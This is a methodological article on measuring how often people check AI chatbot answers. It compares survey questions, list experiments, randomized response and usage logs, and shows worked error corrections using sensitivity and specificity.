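In F-Secure's April 2026 survey, 89.5% of users accepted responsibility for checking AI answers, but only 29.9% said they check regularly, a contrast the company emphasises. Another 34.6% said they check only sometimes, and 35.5% rarely or never. F-Secure sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in finding risky habits. Its report does not give the wording of the questions.

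The report describes the 89.5% in two ways, as people who accept "full or partial" responsibility and as people who say it is "fully or mostly" theirs. This wording matters because someone who thinks the AI company bears most of the responsibility would fit only the first description. The report also applies the 35.5% to all answers in one place and to answers that "sound confident" in another. Its headline says that 70.1% check only sometimes, rarely or never, but the same data would support a headline that 64.5% check at least sometimes.

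Whatever the exact wording, a question about responsibility concerns a norm, while a question about frequency concerns behaviour. A driver can accept full responsibility for her tyre pressure but check it only twice a year. Accepting responsibility for an AI answer may also just mean accepting blame if it is wrong. If the same people answered both questions, at least 59.6% of users (89.5% minus 29.9%) accept responsibility without claiming to check regularly. These users aren't necessarily inconsistent or careless, since 37.5% of users said that having no reliable source to check against stops them from checking. The 59.6-point difference also doesn't measure the gap between what people say and what they do, because both figures are self-reported.

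A frequency question should come before a question about responsibility, which could otherwise remind people of the norm of checking just before they estimate how often they do it. Even then, answers about checking may seem inconsistent. In F-Secure's survey, 35.5% of users said they rarely or never check, but only 30.9% reported having relied on an answer without checking it. Some people who rarely or never check probably did not report relying on an unchecked answer, perhaps because they don't act on what chatbots tell them or because they skimmed the list of behaviours.

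### Rewriting the question

Each version below fixes a problem in the one before it:

| Question | Options | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| How often do you check AI answers? | Never to always | "Check" and "AI answers" are unclear |
| How often do you compare a chatbot's answer with a web page, a person or a test? | Never to always | It gives no period |
| In the past seven days, how often did you compare a chatbot's answer with a web page, a person or a test? | Never to always | "Often" has no fixed meaning |
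| In the past seven days, how many answers did a chatbot give you, and how many did you compare with a web page, a person or a test? | Two numbers | Few people can count either |
| Think of the last answer a chatbot gave you. Did you compare it with a web page, a person or a test? | Yes or no | It covers one case per person |

In a questionnaire, the last version could read:

> Think of the last answer an AI chatbot gave you before you opened this survey. What was it about, and what did you need it for?
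>
> Did you do any of the following to find out whether it was correct? Please answer yes or no for each.
>
> - Read it through to see whether it made sense
> - Asked the same chatbot or another AI system
> - Opened a page it cited and read the relevant part
> - Searched for the information separately
> - Asked a person
> - Tested it, for example by redoing a calculation
>
> Do you still intend to check it?

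The opening question helps people remember, because what happened and who was involved are better cues than a date. Reading through the answer is a separate item, so Helen can report it without the researcher mistaking it for a comparison with a web page. The final question identifies people who have not checked yet but might still do so.

Asking about the last case cannot show whether Helen is a careful person, because she may have checked one answer and accepted the previous 20 without checking. It can only estimate a rate for a group, and the group must be fairly large. If 20% of a random sample of 1,000 people checked their last answer, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, but for a subgroup of 100 it is about eight. Few people's last answer will have been about medicine, so rare subjects like this are hard to study. A researcher can ask about the last medical answer instead,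 but that may have been months ago.

The result is also a share of people's last answers, which can differ greatly from the share of all answers. If 90 people each get one answer a day and check half of them, while ten people each get 50 a day and check 5%, then on average 45.5% of the group would report having checked their last answer. But the group gets 590 answers a day and checks 70 of them, or about 12%. Weighting each person by the number of answers they get would correct this if people could report that number accurately, but the Facebook results suggest that many cannot.

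People may also choose a memorable case instead of the latest one, and answers they checked are probably easier to remember. Asking them to look at their chat history first would help, although it might also lead them to check the answer then and there. The question makes remembering easier, but someone who wants to look careful can still say yes without having checked.

### Asking during the day

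To learn about individuals, a researcher can repeatedly ask them about recent cases. In experience sampling, participants get short questions on their phones several times a day, such as "Has a chatbot given you an answer since the last message?" and "What did you do with it?" Two weeks of this could produce dozens of cases per person, each reported within a few hours. But people tire of frequent messages. *Measuring affective symptoms of depression in aphasia* reports that researchers developing a mood survey for people with a language impairment first proposed five messages a day, then settled on four after consulting participants.

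For research on checking, the greater risk is reactivity. Someone who has just reported accepting an answer unchecked may check the next one, either because the question reminded them to or because they expect another message. The messages can also make reports less accurate. Participants may learn that answering no to the first question lets them skip the rest, and if a message arrives too soon, the report will leave out checks made later.

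A researcher can test for reactivity by randomly assigning participants to two groups. One group answers questions about checking from the first day. Until the last day, the other group gets the same number of messages but answers only questions about what it uses AI for. Both groups answer the checking questions on the last day. If the first group reports checking 45% of AI answers and the second reports 30%, the earlier questions probably raised the reported rate by about 15 points. The comparison cannot show whether participants checked more or learned which answer sounded better.

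## Estimating how far people overstate their checking

Suppose Daniel, a junior accountant, accepted his last chatbot answer without checking it. A survey asks whether he compared it with a web page, a person or a test. He understands the question but says yes. Social desirability bias, which also inflated Marta's claim, can lead people to answer falsely even when the question is well written. Researchers who have no record of what people did can still try to estimate how many falsely say they checked, by asking people about their peers or by letting respondents hide their own answers among others.

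### Looking good to others and to oneself

Daniel could have two different reasons for saying yes. He may want the researcher, or a manager who might see the results, to think well of him, which psychologists call impression management. Or he may see himself as careful and assume he must have checked, in which case he is deceiving himself and wouldn't think of his answer as a lie. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the bias, adds a third motive, the fear of practical consequences such as losing a job.

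A promise of anonymity can reduce impression management and fear if Daniel believes it. It doesn't reduce self-deception, because he would still have to admit the truth to himself. Bursztyn and colleagues describe a Norwegian experiment that randomly assigned people to a phone or web interview after the 2019 local elections. On the phone, 4.2% falsely said they had voted, compared with 2.8% online, while 0.3% in each group falsely said they had not. Removing the interviewer therefore reduced false claims of voting by about a third. Self-deception may explain some of the rest, but so may poor memory or doubts about anonymity. Stressing anonymity too heavily can also make a harmless question seem risky.

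### Hiding AI use and exaggerating care

This bias can affect a survey about checking in two ways, because people may hide that they use AI and may also exaggerate how carefully they use it. Surveys usually ask about checking only if people say they use AI, so those who hide their use are not asked.

Some students want to hide their AI use. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (2026) asked students to rate statements such as "I intend to keep my use of AI tools private", and someone with that intention may also hide it in a survey. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), a study of shame and guilt among computing students in North America, used trained students as interviewers so that participants didn't have to admit their AI use to a lecturer. The study still warns that participants may have underreported or reframed what they did.

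Suppose 90 people at a firm use AI, and 30 of them hide it. Of the 60 who admit it, 30 checked their last answer, as did six of the 30 who hide it, so the true rate is 36 out of 90, or 40%. A survey that asks only the 60 about checking will show 50% if they all answer honestly, and 60% if six of them claim a check they never made. Half of that 20-point error comes from leaving out the people who hide their AI use, so more honest answers about checking would not remove that half.

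The hidden users might instead check more than the others. Someone who passes off a chatbot's report as their own has a strong reason to remove any error that would give them away. If 24 of the 30 had checked, the true rate would be 60%, and the survey would be right by coincidence.

In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), the economist Alex Imas says that people whose employers encourage AI may instead claim to use it more than they do. Some of them would then answer questions about whether they checked AI answers they never received.

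### Asking students about other students

In the best-known study of this bias in reports of AI use, *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own AI use and that of their peers. About 60% said they used AI, and about 90% said their peers did. The most common answer for students' own use was zero to one day a week, while the median estimate for peers was four to five days.

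According to the University of Chicago's summary of the study, both questions should give estimates of the same number, because every respondent is also somebody else's peer. This holds only if students answer honestly and know what other students do. The researchers suspected that students were not answering honestly, and asked another 98 undergraduates to explain the gap between the two figures. Many cited shame, saying that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the work alone. Ling and colleagues conclude that social desirability bias is a key cause of the gap.

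The rival explanation is that students overestimate how much their peers use ChatGPT. As The Hechinger Report points out, students hear each other talk about ChatGPT and see it open on laptops, and they are known to overestimate how much other students drink. Asking people to explain the gap cannot show which explanation is right, because they can only offer opinions about why others answered as they did. Imas acknowledges that he has no record of actual use. He estimates it at 90%, partly because he sees ChatGPT on students' screens when he walks through his class, but students see the same screens and could be misled by them.

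The wording may also have produced part of the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, 90% of respondents believed that "the average student on campus uses AI". If 60% of students use AI, every respondent could truthfully say that the average student does, so the gap could appear even if nobody hid their own use or misjudged other students' use. Asking what percentage of students use AI would avoid this problem, and the question about days per week is less prone to it.

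Later surveys do not show who was right. *Research paper* (2026) summarizes a spring 2026 survey by Eleanor Henricksen and John Gallagher at an unnamed university, in which 84% of the students surveyed reported using generative AI at least weekly. Students may use AI more than when Ling and colleagues asked, or they may be less ashamed to admit it.

### Using peer questions for checking

Ling and colleagues measured AI use, not checking. A similar study of checking could ask people how many of their last ten chatbot answers they compared with a web page, a person or a test, and how many a typical colleague would have compared. Suppose the averages were 5.5 and 3.5. Reading the difference as 20 points of exaggeration would require three assumptions:

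- Respondents have the same acts and the same group of people in mind for both questions.
- They know how often their colleagues check.
- They judge their colleagues as fairly as they judge themselves.

The second is doubtful because checking is much harder to see than AI use. Daniel can see a chatbot on a colleague's screen, but a search to test its answer looks like any other search. The third is doubtful because many people believe they are more careful than average. If they underestimate how much their colleagues check, the two averages will differ even when everyone reports their own checking correctly.

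Bursztyn and colleagues describe a variant that could reduce the last problem. In studies of political opinion, researchers asked some participants how many people would say they agreed with a policy, and asked others how many would truly agree. A survey on checking could ask half its respondents what share of colleagues would say they had checked their last answer, and ask the other half what share had actually checked it. Both questions concern colleagues, so a low opinion of them should affect both answers. The difference between the two groups' answers would measure how much exaggeration people expect, which may differ from the actual amount.

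### List experiments

A list experiment lets people report their own behaviour without revealing it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups and ask how many statements on a list are true of them. Both groups see the same statements, except that one group's list has an extra one about the sensitive subject. For checking, the longer list could be:

> How many of these statements are true of you? Please give only the number.
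>
> - I have used a chatbot more than once
> - I pay for a chatbot subscription
> - I have asked a chatbot about food
> - I have used a chatbot to write an email
> - I compared the last answer a chatbot gave me with a web page, a person or a test

Suppose the average count is 2.10 for the group without the last statement and 2.45 for the group with it. The groups are otherwise alike, so the difference of 0.35 should come from the added statement, and an estimated 35% of people checked their last answer. If 55% of a third group say they checked when asked directly, people appear to overstate their checking by 20 percentage points.

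If Daniel answers "three", nobody can tell whether he checked, but an answer of "zero" would show that he did not. When the sensitive act is desirable, the list therefore needs at least one statement that is true of nearly everyone, such as the first one above.

The method gives respondents privacy at a high cost in precision. Suppose each group has 500 people and the counts have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the difference is

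√(1²/500 + 1²/500) = √0.004 ≈ 0.063

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times this, or about 12 percentage points, so the estimate of 35% is compatible with anything from 23% to 47%. If the third group also has 500 people, the exaggeration could be anywhere from 7 to 33 points. Reducing the margin on the 35% to 3 points would take about 8,500 people in each of the two list groups.

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, reach a similar result from typical published experiments. They calculate that a list experiment has about 14 times the variance of a direct question, so it would need 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. A study of 1,000 people would have an 80% chance of detecting bias in the direct answers only if that bias exceeded 16 points. In a double list experiment, everyone answers two lists with different ordinary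 statements, and only one list includes the sensitive statement. This roughly halves the variance, which would reduce the 12-point margin to about nine.

The amount by which people overstate their checking could easily be too small for a survey of 1,000 people to detect. Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with list experiments in 68 cases where researchers expected people to overreport something. The direct answers were 12 points higher on average, but the results varied so much that Blair and colleagues would expect the difference in a new case to fall anywhere between −13 and +36 points.

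### When people don't count

These calculations assume that people count honestly and carefully. Someone in a hurry may pick a plausible number instead of counting. If such picks are random, they average 2 when the range is zero to four and 2.5 when it is zero to five. The average difference between the groups among these people is then 0.5, whatever they actually did, which pulls the overall estimate towards 50%.

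Random answers in a list experiment could make people appear to overstate their checking when they don't. Suppose 80% of respondents checked their last answer and say so when asked directly, but 20% of respondents answer the list question with a random number. The list experiment would give 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%, and a researcher would conclude that people overstate their checking by six points. Some of the 12 points that Blair and colleagues found could have the same cause.

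Kuhn and Vivyan (2021), in *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, tested how serious such errors are. They studied voting, which, like checking, people may claim to have done to look good. After the 2017 general elections in New Zealand and Britain, they compared answers from New Zealanders and Londoners with official records of who had voted.

| Error | New Zealand, direct | New Zealand, list | London, direct | London, list |
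|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voters counted as voters | 29% | 39% | 27% | 43% |
| Voters counted as non-voters | 0.2% | 7.5% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

As expected from social desirability bias, the direct questions produced many false claims to have voted and almost no false denials. The lists did not reduce the false claims and seem to have increased them, though that difference could be due to chance. They also misclassified more voters as non-voters, though in London this increase could also be due to chance. Overall, the lists were 7 to 8 points less accurate than the direct questions.

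The lists gave higher estimates of non-voting than the direct questions did, and came closer to the official rate for the whole population. This was because they misclassified voters as non-voters, not because more non-voters admitted the truth. Without individual records, the error would have looked like an improvement. In London, the lists did worst among people who answered quickly and could not recall the first or last statement.

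### Randomized response

Randomized response uses chance to protect respondents' privacy. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people, "Did you accept the last answer a chatbot gave you without checking it?" Each person privately flips a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails say yes regardless, so nobody can tell whether a particular yes is an admission. If 175 people say no, they should all be among the roughly 500 who got heads, so the estimate is that 35% checked. The margin of error is about 5 points, much smaller than the list experiment's 12.

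But the method requires people who did check to say they didn't whenever the coin lands on tails. If 50 of them refuse because they don't want to look careless, 225 people will say no, and the estimate will rise to 45%. Trust is also a problem. In one set of experiments that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, over 79% of participants said they understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the method to keep them fully anonymous.

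### How well the indirect methods work

Many studies judge list experiments and randomized response by whether they produce more admissions than direct questions, and on average they do. But Bursztyn and colleagues point out that confused people can also produce extra admissions. Only individual records can separate true admissions from false ones, and the review found just two list experiments that had used such records. One was Kuhn and Vivyan's study. The other measured tax evasion by firms in Uganda, where false reports made up about 18% of the evasion that the list recorded, compared with 5% for direct questions. Direct questions were unreliable too, since 85% of tax evaders denied evading. Randomized response also did poorly against individual records in many settings, and it sometimes produced impossible negative rates.

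Neither method corrects for self-deception, because both rely on respondents admitting the truth to themselves. If Daniel sincerely believes that he checked, he will count the statement as true on a list too. Matching results from a list experiment and a direct question therefore don't prove that people report accurately. The methods also don't correct errors caused by faulty memory or question wording.

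Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used a list experiment to study cheating with ChatGPT among 1,386 Vietnamese undergraduates in May 2023. When asked directly, 9.6% said they had cheated, while the list experiment gave an estimate of 23.7%. The difference of 14 points has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to 28 points. The two methods gave nearly the same result for intentions to cheat in future.

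The imprecision is obvious in smaller groups. Nguyen and Goto estimate that about 33% of women in their later years of study had cheated, 43 percentage points more than among newly enrolled women. These figures imply a cheating rate of about −10% among newly enrolled women, which is impossible.

Kapoor, writing for the University of California, describes a much larger study that also used an indirect method. It surveyed more than 95,000 students in spring 2024 and found that at least 9% of those who used AI had used it to cheat. Igor Chirikov, who led the study, considers the figure conservative because students first had to recognize that what they did was against the rules. Similarly, letting people answer privately about their checking would not settle what counts as a check.

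A limited search turned up no study that used peer questions, a list experiment or randomized response to measure how often people check AI answers. The 12-point average for other desirable acts is therefore only a rough guide to how much people exaggerate their checking.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Motive it may address | When to use it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous online question | Impression management and fear | In most surveys | People distrust the promise or deceive themselves |
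| Forgiving introduction | Impression management and self-deception | Together with a direct question | It has no effect, or suggests which answer to give |
| Peer question | Mainly self-deception | In close groups whose members see each other's work | People misjudge their peers |
| List experiment | Impression management and fear | With several thousand people, when large exaggeration is likely | Careless counting and a wide margin of error |
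| Randomized response | Impression management and fear | When admitting the truth could be costly and people can follow the rules | People distrust or disobey the coin |

Most surveys of checking should rely on an anonymous online question about the respondent's last AI answer. A short introduction such as "People often don't have time to look things up" may make it easier to admit not checking, but researchers should not expect much from it. Kuhn and Vivyan began both of their direct questions by saying that a lot of people hadn't managed to vote, and more than a quarter of non-voters still claimed they had. Researchers with several thousand respondents could also give a list experiment to a random part of the sample, so that the direct question remains available if the list experiment fails.

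It also helps to ask respondents, at the very end, which answer they think others would approve of. People in an audit firm may feel pressure to say they check everything, while people in a sales team with tight deadlines may worry more about seeming slow and understate their checking.

When an employer surveys staff after training them to check AI answers, the staff also know from the training which response sounds good. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest contacting participants again later for what appears to be an unrelated study. If reported checking rises by 20 points in a survey at the end of the course but by only five points in a separate survey a month later, some of the first increase was probably an attempt to please the trainer. Some staff may also have checked more for a few weeks and then stopped, and the employer could not distinguish between these explanations using the two surveys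 alone.

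## Reading usage logs for signs of checking

Even a survey that hides individual answers depends on what people choose to tell the researcher. A usage log records what people did, so poor memory and a wish to look careful can't distort it. But every log covers only some of the ways to check an answer.

Suppose Ruth, a travel agent, spends an afternoon planning a client's trip with a chatbot and Google's AI summaries, and checks eight of their answers. Three records of this work could exist. The chatbot company has the text of her conversations, and Google has her clicks on links in its summaries. Ruth also belongs to a browsing panel, which uses tracking software to record the browsing on her work computer.

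| Ruth's check | Conversation text | Clicks on summaries | Browsing panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the chatbot for evidence of a visa rule | Yes | No | No |
| Opened a page the chatbot cited | No | No | Yes |
| Opened a page a Google summary cited | No | Yes | Yes |
| Searched separately for a baggage limit | No | No | Yes |
| Looked up a train time on her phone | No | No | No |
| Asked a colleague about a hotel | No | No | No |
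| Added up the fares on paper | No | No | No |
| Compared a flight time with what she knew | No | No | No |

The conversation text contains one of the eight checks, the click record contains one, and the panel contains three. A researcher who managed to obtain all three records would still find only four checks, because one appears in two of the records.

### Conversation logs

For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic searched the logs of its chatbot, Claude, for signs of skilled use. After screening out greetings, test messages and small talk, it took 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. A language model then answered 11 yes/no questions about each conversation, one for each behaviour being counted. (A program that sorts items this way is called a classifier.) The behaviours came from a list of 24, and Anthropic left out the other 13 because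 they happen outside the chat.

The classifier marked 8.7% of the conversations as showing "checks facts and claims that matter", the lowest share for any of the 11 behaviours. Two other behaviours are close to checking. In 15.8% of conversations, users questioned reasoning that did not hold up, and in 20.3% they pointed out that the AI might be missing context. If all three counted as checks, between 20.3% and 44.8% of conversations would include one, depending on how often the behaviours occurred together.

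The 8.7% is a share of conversations, so it also depends on their length. If every conversation had six answers and users checked each with the same probability, they would check only 1.5% of answers. At that rate, 26% of conversations with 20 answers would contain a check. The definition of checking can matter even more. Biswas and Lin's rate for questioned or disputed answers was 28.7%.

Anthropic reports that its results were similar from day to day and in six languages. This shows that the classifiers were consistent, but they could have made the same errors throughout. The report does not include the classifiers' instructions or how often they agreed with human readers.

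About 12% of the conversations produced what Anthropic calls artifacts, such as documents, code or interactive tools. Users checked facts in 5.5% of these conversations, compared with 9.2% of the others. The difference is too large to be chance, but Anthropic offers several explanations. People may trust work that looks finished. Facts may matter less in such tasks, for example when someone designs a screen layout. Or people may check the result elsewhere, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. Anthropic also warns that users may compare an answer with their own knowledge and write nothing about it.

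Anthropic's later interviews suggest that checks outside the chat are common, at least among keen users. In *How people check Claude's work* (September 2026), an AI interviewer questioned 129 people who had signed up for Anthropic's courses, and 51% described comparing Claude's work with something outside the conversation, such as a source document, their own data, a test, another person or another AI. Anthropic did not link the interviews to chat logs, so nobody knows how many of these checks the classifiers would have found. The 51% is also a share of people describing their work, so subtracting 8.7% from it would not give a reporting gap.

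Conversation logs can also contain messages that look like checks when the user hasn't verified anything. In the diary study *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), three reflections included an intention to verify information but no description of doing so. One participant wrote, "I am not sure how accurate that is". A classifier might count such a remark in a chat as a check, even if the user then accepted the answer.

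A user may also be checking something other than the AI. In the Reuters Institute's *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026), researcher Amy Ross Arguedas says that about a third of people who use chatbots for news report using them to evaluate news sources. Someone who asks whether a newspaper is reliable is checking the newspaper, but a classifier may label the question as a check on the chatbot because the wording can be similar.

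### Clicks on AI summaries

Google can record clicks on its summaries directly, but outsiders usually have to infer them from browsing histories. For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 900 US adults shared the addresses of the pages they visited on tracked devices in March 2025. About 58% made at least one search that produced an AI summary.

People clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

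Pew did not observe the clicks themselves. It looked at the next address each person visited and counted a click on the summary if that address matched one of the first three links the summary cited. Several things could make the count wrong:

- A click on the fourth link or a later one did not count as a click on the summary. Most summaries (88%) cited at least three sources, though Pew does not say how many cited more.
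- Pew reran the searches between April 7 and 17 to collect the summaries. Google may have shown different links, or no summary at all, when the person searched in March.
- Only the next page mattered, so someone who opened an ordinary result, went back and then opened a cited page did not count as clicking on the summary.
- If a link appeared in both places, Pew credited the click to the summary, which could make the 1% too high.

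Researchers can avoid the second problem by saving each page as the user sees it. *SearchLog* (2026) describes a browser extension for laboratory studies that records AI summaries along with searches and clicks. Its developers built it partly because people can now read an answer on the results page without clicking anything.

Pew's 1% figure deliberately covers only clicks on the summary, so its largest omission is checking done elsewhere. After visiting a page with a summary, people clicked on the summary 1% of the time, clicked on an ordinary result 8% of the time, and ended the session 26% of the time. In the remaining 65% of cases, they went to another Google page or to a site that was not among the collected links. This group would include someone who doubted a summary and searched for the official rules, along with everyone who had moved on to another subject.

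The 1% is also a share of visits, and the share of people who click could be much higher. Pew's panel made about 12,600 different searches that produced summaries, or roughly 24 for each person who saw any. If each person had 24 visits with a 1% chance of clicking each time, about 21% would click at least once during the month.

The difference between 8% and 15% does not by itself show that summaries discourage clicking, because summaries appear more often for some kinds of searches than for others. Only 8% of one- or two-word searches produced a summary, compared with 53% of searches with ten words or more. A person who types just "weather" or the name of a shop wants something different from a person who types a full question. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which infers clicks in much the same way and also reports 1%, tries to separate the effect of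 summaries from those of the search and the user with a statistical model. Xu and colleagues cite a more direct test, an experiment that assigned summaries at random and found that they reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Summaries therefore seem to reduce clicking, but this need not mean that people check less, since they used to need those clicks to get an answer at all.

### From a chatbot to other sites

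A browsing panel can also show what people do around a chatbot session. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) used browsing records from US desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. They identified 409,133 ChatGPT sessions from browser requests to the site, and counted reloading the same conversation within an hour as part of the same session.

People went from ChatGPT to an outside site in 5.4% of sessions. The monthly rate rose from about 2.6% to a peak of about 6.7% as OpenAI gave more users access to web search within ChatGPT. In July 2025, the one month with good data on individual messages, people visited an outside site after 1.3% of messages. Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visits from ChatGPT to another site.

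These figures leave out some visits that could be checks. Shi and colleagues counted a visit only if the browser reported that the user had come from ChatGPT. They also excluded document downloads, so they would miss someone who checked a tax rule in an official PDF. The panel did not cover phones.

In the same data, the household had a visit to or from Google, Bing or Yahoo within 30 minutes before or after 79% of ChatGPT sessions. This doesn't show that people verify most ChatGPT conversations with a search engine, because Shi and colleagues could not see what people typed into either service and so could not tell whether a search concerned the chatbot's answer. The figure includes searches made before the session, some perhaps by people who turned to ChatGPT when the search failed. It would also include using Google to find ChatGPT's website, or searching for a restaurant while a chatbot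 drafted an email.

A study that had the text of both the answers and the searches could look for searches that repeat a name, number or claim from an answer. Without that text, a researcher could count the searches made after each ChatGPT session and compare them with the same household's searches at the same hour on days without ChatGPT. If a search followed 50% of sessions and 42% of the matching periods, the excess would be eight percentage points. Some of that excess could still come from further reading, or from a new project that led the person to use both ChatGPT and search more.

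Longer-term changes in searching are just as ambiguous. Shi and colleagues followed 1,008 households that began using ChatGPT regularly. Compared with households that had not yet started, they made about nine more ordinary searches a week during the first four weeks (roughly a quarter more) and about 14 fewer by weeks 20 to 30 (39% less). New users might search more at first to check ChatGPT's answers, then check less as they come to trust it. But a job hunt might have led them both to search more and to start using ChatGPT. They might also have kept checking at the same rate while ChatGPT replaced enough of their other searches to lower the total.

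Logs that cover only one tool can also miss checking done elsewhere. While piloting their experiment, Yazan and colleagues found that participants abandoned the search button provided and used Google instead, so a count of button clicks would have missed those searches.

### Why people click

A click on a cited link may not be a check, even if it is recorded perfectly. Ruth might open a cited hotel page to check the chatbot's price, or because she wants to book a room or look at the photographs. The page people land on gives some indication of why they clicked. Shi and colleagues could classify the destination of 5,318 visits from ChatGPT, and 24.4% of these went to a site's homepage. A homepage can confirm that a company exists, but it seldom contains a passage that supports a specific claim.

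Shi and colleagues also found that the rate of outside visits varied with what else people were doing. It was 13.6% for ChatGPT sessions surrounded mainly by visits to technical sites for software developers, and 12.9% for those surrounded by academic research sites. Developers and academics may check more than other people, or they may more often need to download a program or read a whole paper.

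People may not click through to sources mainly to check AI answers, because those who distrust the answers report clicking less often than those who trust them. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) asked people in six countries who had recently seen AI answers in search results how often they clicked through to the sources. Of those who trusted the answers, 46% said they always or often did, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them.

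The report suggests that people may use the links to learn more about a subject rather than to validate the answer, in which case most clicks are not checks. It also suggests that people may check the sources, find that they match the answer, and come to trust it. Many clicks would then be checks, and people who trust AI answers might have good reason to.

Third, people who distrust the summary may skip it and its links and go straight to the ordinary results. Some may then compare what they find with the summary, as one respondent described doing with another source. All of these explanations assume that people report their clicks accurately. The survey could help distinguish between them by asking people about their last click and what they hoped to find.

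A log gives weaker clues about why someone opened a cited page. A person who stays on the page for a minute and then returns to tell the chatbot that its figure is wrong was probably checking, even if they clicked for another reason, while someone who goes on to a payment page probably was not. Most visits will fit neither pattern, so researchers will count some visits as checks when they were not, and they have to try to correct for this.

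### Correcting an observed rate

The correction requires the record's sensitivity, which is the share of real checks that it detects, and its specificity, which is the share of unchecked cases that it correctly records as unchecked. Epidemiologists use the same two measures to correct disease rates for the errors of a medical test.

In this invented example, a chatbot company finds signs of checking in 9% of its conversations. Its method has a sensitivity of 0.30, so it detects 30% of the conversations in which the user checked something, whether in the chat or elsewhere. Its specificity is 0.97, so it wrongly flags 3% of the others.

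The observed rate is made up of real checks that the method detected and false ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Multiplying out the last part and collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

The true rate is therefore:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

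With the invented values, this is (0.09 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.30 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.27, or about 22%.

If users checked answers in 222 of 1,000 conversations, the method would detect about 67 of them. It would also wrongly find checks in about 23 of the other 778, for a total of about 90, or 9%. About a quarter of the apparent checks would be false, and the method would miss more than two-thirds of the real ones.

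The formula also gives the right answer for Marta, the payroll officer whose browser extension recorded two of her five checks and no false ones. The extension's sensitivity was 0.40 and its specificity was 1, so her observed rate of 10% becomes 0.10 / 0.40 = 25%.

### How little the log settles

In practice the company would know the 9% precisely but have only a rough idea of the other two values. The table shows what the true rate would be under different assumptions about those values, with the 9% held fixed.

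| Sensitivity | Specificity 0.94 | Specificity 0.97 | Specificity 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 75% | 86% | 90% |
| 0.20 | 21% | 35% | 45% |
| 0.30 | 13% | 22% | 30% |
| 0.50 | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 0.80 | 4% | 8% | 11% |

At a specificity of 0.97, the true rate of checking could be anything from 8% to 86%, depending on the sensitivity, so the log is consistent with people checking rarely or nearly always. It does rule out a few combinations of sensitivity and specificity. For example, a sensitivity below 0.09 would require more than 100% of conversations to contain a check.

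A larger log would not help, because with about 10,000 conversations the margin of error on the 9% is only about 0.6 percentage points. Analysing a million would reduce that margin but leave every figure in the table unchanged.

Specificity matters most when the observed rate is very low, as with Pew's 1% for clicks inside summaries. If people who aren't checking click a link in one visit out of 100, because they want to read more or buy something, those clicks could account for the entire 1%, and the corrected rate would be zero. If every click were a check, but only a twentieth of checks involved a click, the corrected rate would be 20%.

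Comparisons between groups can also mislead, because sensitivity may differ between them. Suppose Anthropic's fact-checking classifier had a specificity of 0.97 for all conversations, but detected 31% of the checks in ordinary conversations and only 14% where Claude produced documents or code. It would then report roughly 9.2% and 5.5% even if the true rate were about 22% in both groups. That difference in sensitivity is plausible, since a user can test code by running it without writing anything in the chat. So the 3.7-point drop is evidence of less visible checking in those conversations, but doesn't establish that people check less overall.

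The same applies to changes over time. If people began asking a second chatbot instead of challenging the first one, the first company's log would show less checking even if people checked as often as before.

### Estimating the sensitivity

For a conversation log, sensitivity has two parts. Some checks leave a trace in the text, and the classifier finds some of those traces:

sensitivity = share of checked conversations with a trace × share of traces found

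If 35% of checked conversations contain a trace and the classifier finds 86% of those, the overall sensitivity to checking is about 0.30. A perfect classifier would raise it to only 0.35.

Researchers can estimate the second part by having people read a sample of conversations without seeing the classifier's labels. Shi and colleagues did this for a different task, sorting websites into categories with a language model. One author independently labelled 100 of the sites. The author and the model agreed on 79% of the content categories, but the model found between 60% and 100% of the author's labels, depending on the category. Some categories had only a few sites, so these shares are rough.

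To estimate how many checks the classifier misses, readers need to read plenty of the conversations it marked as unchecked. Suppose it marked 90 of 1,000 conversations as checked, and readers agreed on 72 of them (80%). They also read 300 of the other 910 and found checks in 12 (4%), which implies about 36 missed checks among the 910. The classifier would then have found 72 of 108 visible checks, or two-thirds. But the estimate of missed checks is based on just 12 conversations, so the real share could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%.

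Reading more conversations cannot reveal how many people checked on paper or asked a colleague. To find out, researchers need to track a smaller group's checks in another way, such as by recording the screen and room or asking short questions after each session. They can then see what share of those checks appears in the ordinary log.

If the group checked answers in 200 conversations and the log showed signs of checking in 60 of them, the estimated sensitivity would be 0.30, with a margin of error of about six points. With an observed rate of 9% and a specificity of 0.97, the corrected rate would be between 18% and 29%. This range is far narrower than the one in the table, but it understates the uncertainty because it ignores any error in the specificity and any correlation between the 200 conversations. If the conversations came from only 20 people, the real uncertainty would be larger.

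The same group can provide the specificity, which is the share of unchecked conversations that the log correctly showed as unchecked. For a click record, this means measuring how often people opened a link when they weren't checking.

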